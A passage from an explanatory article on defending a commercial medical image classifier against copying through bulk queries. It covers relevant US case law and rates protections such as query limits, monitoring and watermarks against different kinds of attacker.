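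Collecting answers on a large scale may be unlawful in the United States even if each answer is freely available. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a program gathered millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court held that taking enough of them could amount to improper means, although anyone could request a single quote. Courts have not settled how this would apply to a copied medical classifier.

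Maini and colleagues mention the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as another possible basis for legal action. But in June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are allowed to access information don't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Act is therefore better suited to a case against someone who broke into an account than to one against a paying customer.

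A lawsuit can also produce better evidence than a watermark. A court can order a competitor to hand over its training records, which for a certified product should show where the labels came from. The vendor needs some grounds for suspicion first, so it should keep its query logs for as long as privacy rules allow.

### Matching protections to attackers

A vendor worried about hospitals and competitors copying its model should start with the contract, then limit or charge for scans beyond the customer's normal number of patients. These protections leave the diagnosis unchanged and don't depend on the attacker sending unusual images. The table rates each protection against attackers who have only the access that a product or partner gives them.

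| Protection | Paying hospital with its own scans | Competitor with scans from a partner | Outsider without medical images | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unusual images | Almost none | Weak, unless it sends unsuitable images | Strong | Rejected scans |
| Monitoring accounts | Weak for routine scans, useful for bulk uploads | Useful if it submits public or old scans | Useful | Some loss of privacy, and false accusations |
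| Returning less detail | Weak | Weak to moderate | Moderate, and stronger with many classes | Loss of scores and heatmaps |
| Query limits and pricing | Slows use of the archive | Moderate to strong | Strong | Low if the limit follows the number of patients |
| Proof of work | Almost none | Almost none | Strong | Slower answers, especially for unusual scans |
| Altering answers | Unreliable | Unreliable | Moderate if the product returns probabilities | Wrong diagnoses |
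| Networks trained to resist copying | Untested on medical images | Untested on medical images | Moderate | More computing |
| Watermark or dataset inference | Weak while the copy stays private | Some evidence, with a risk of false accusation | Weak if the vendor can't find the copy | Little, though proof may expose patients' scans |
| Contract and trade-secret law | Strong deterrent | Strong if the contract binds its partner | Weak if anonymous | Restrictions on research and sharing |
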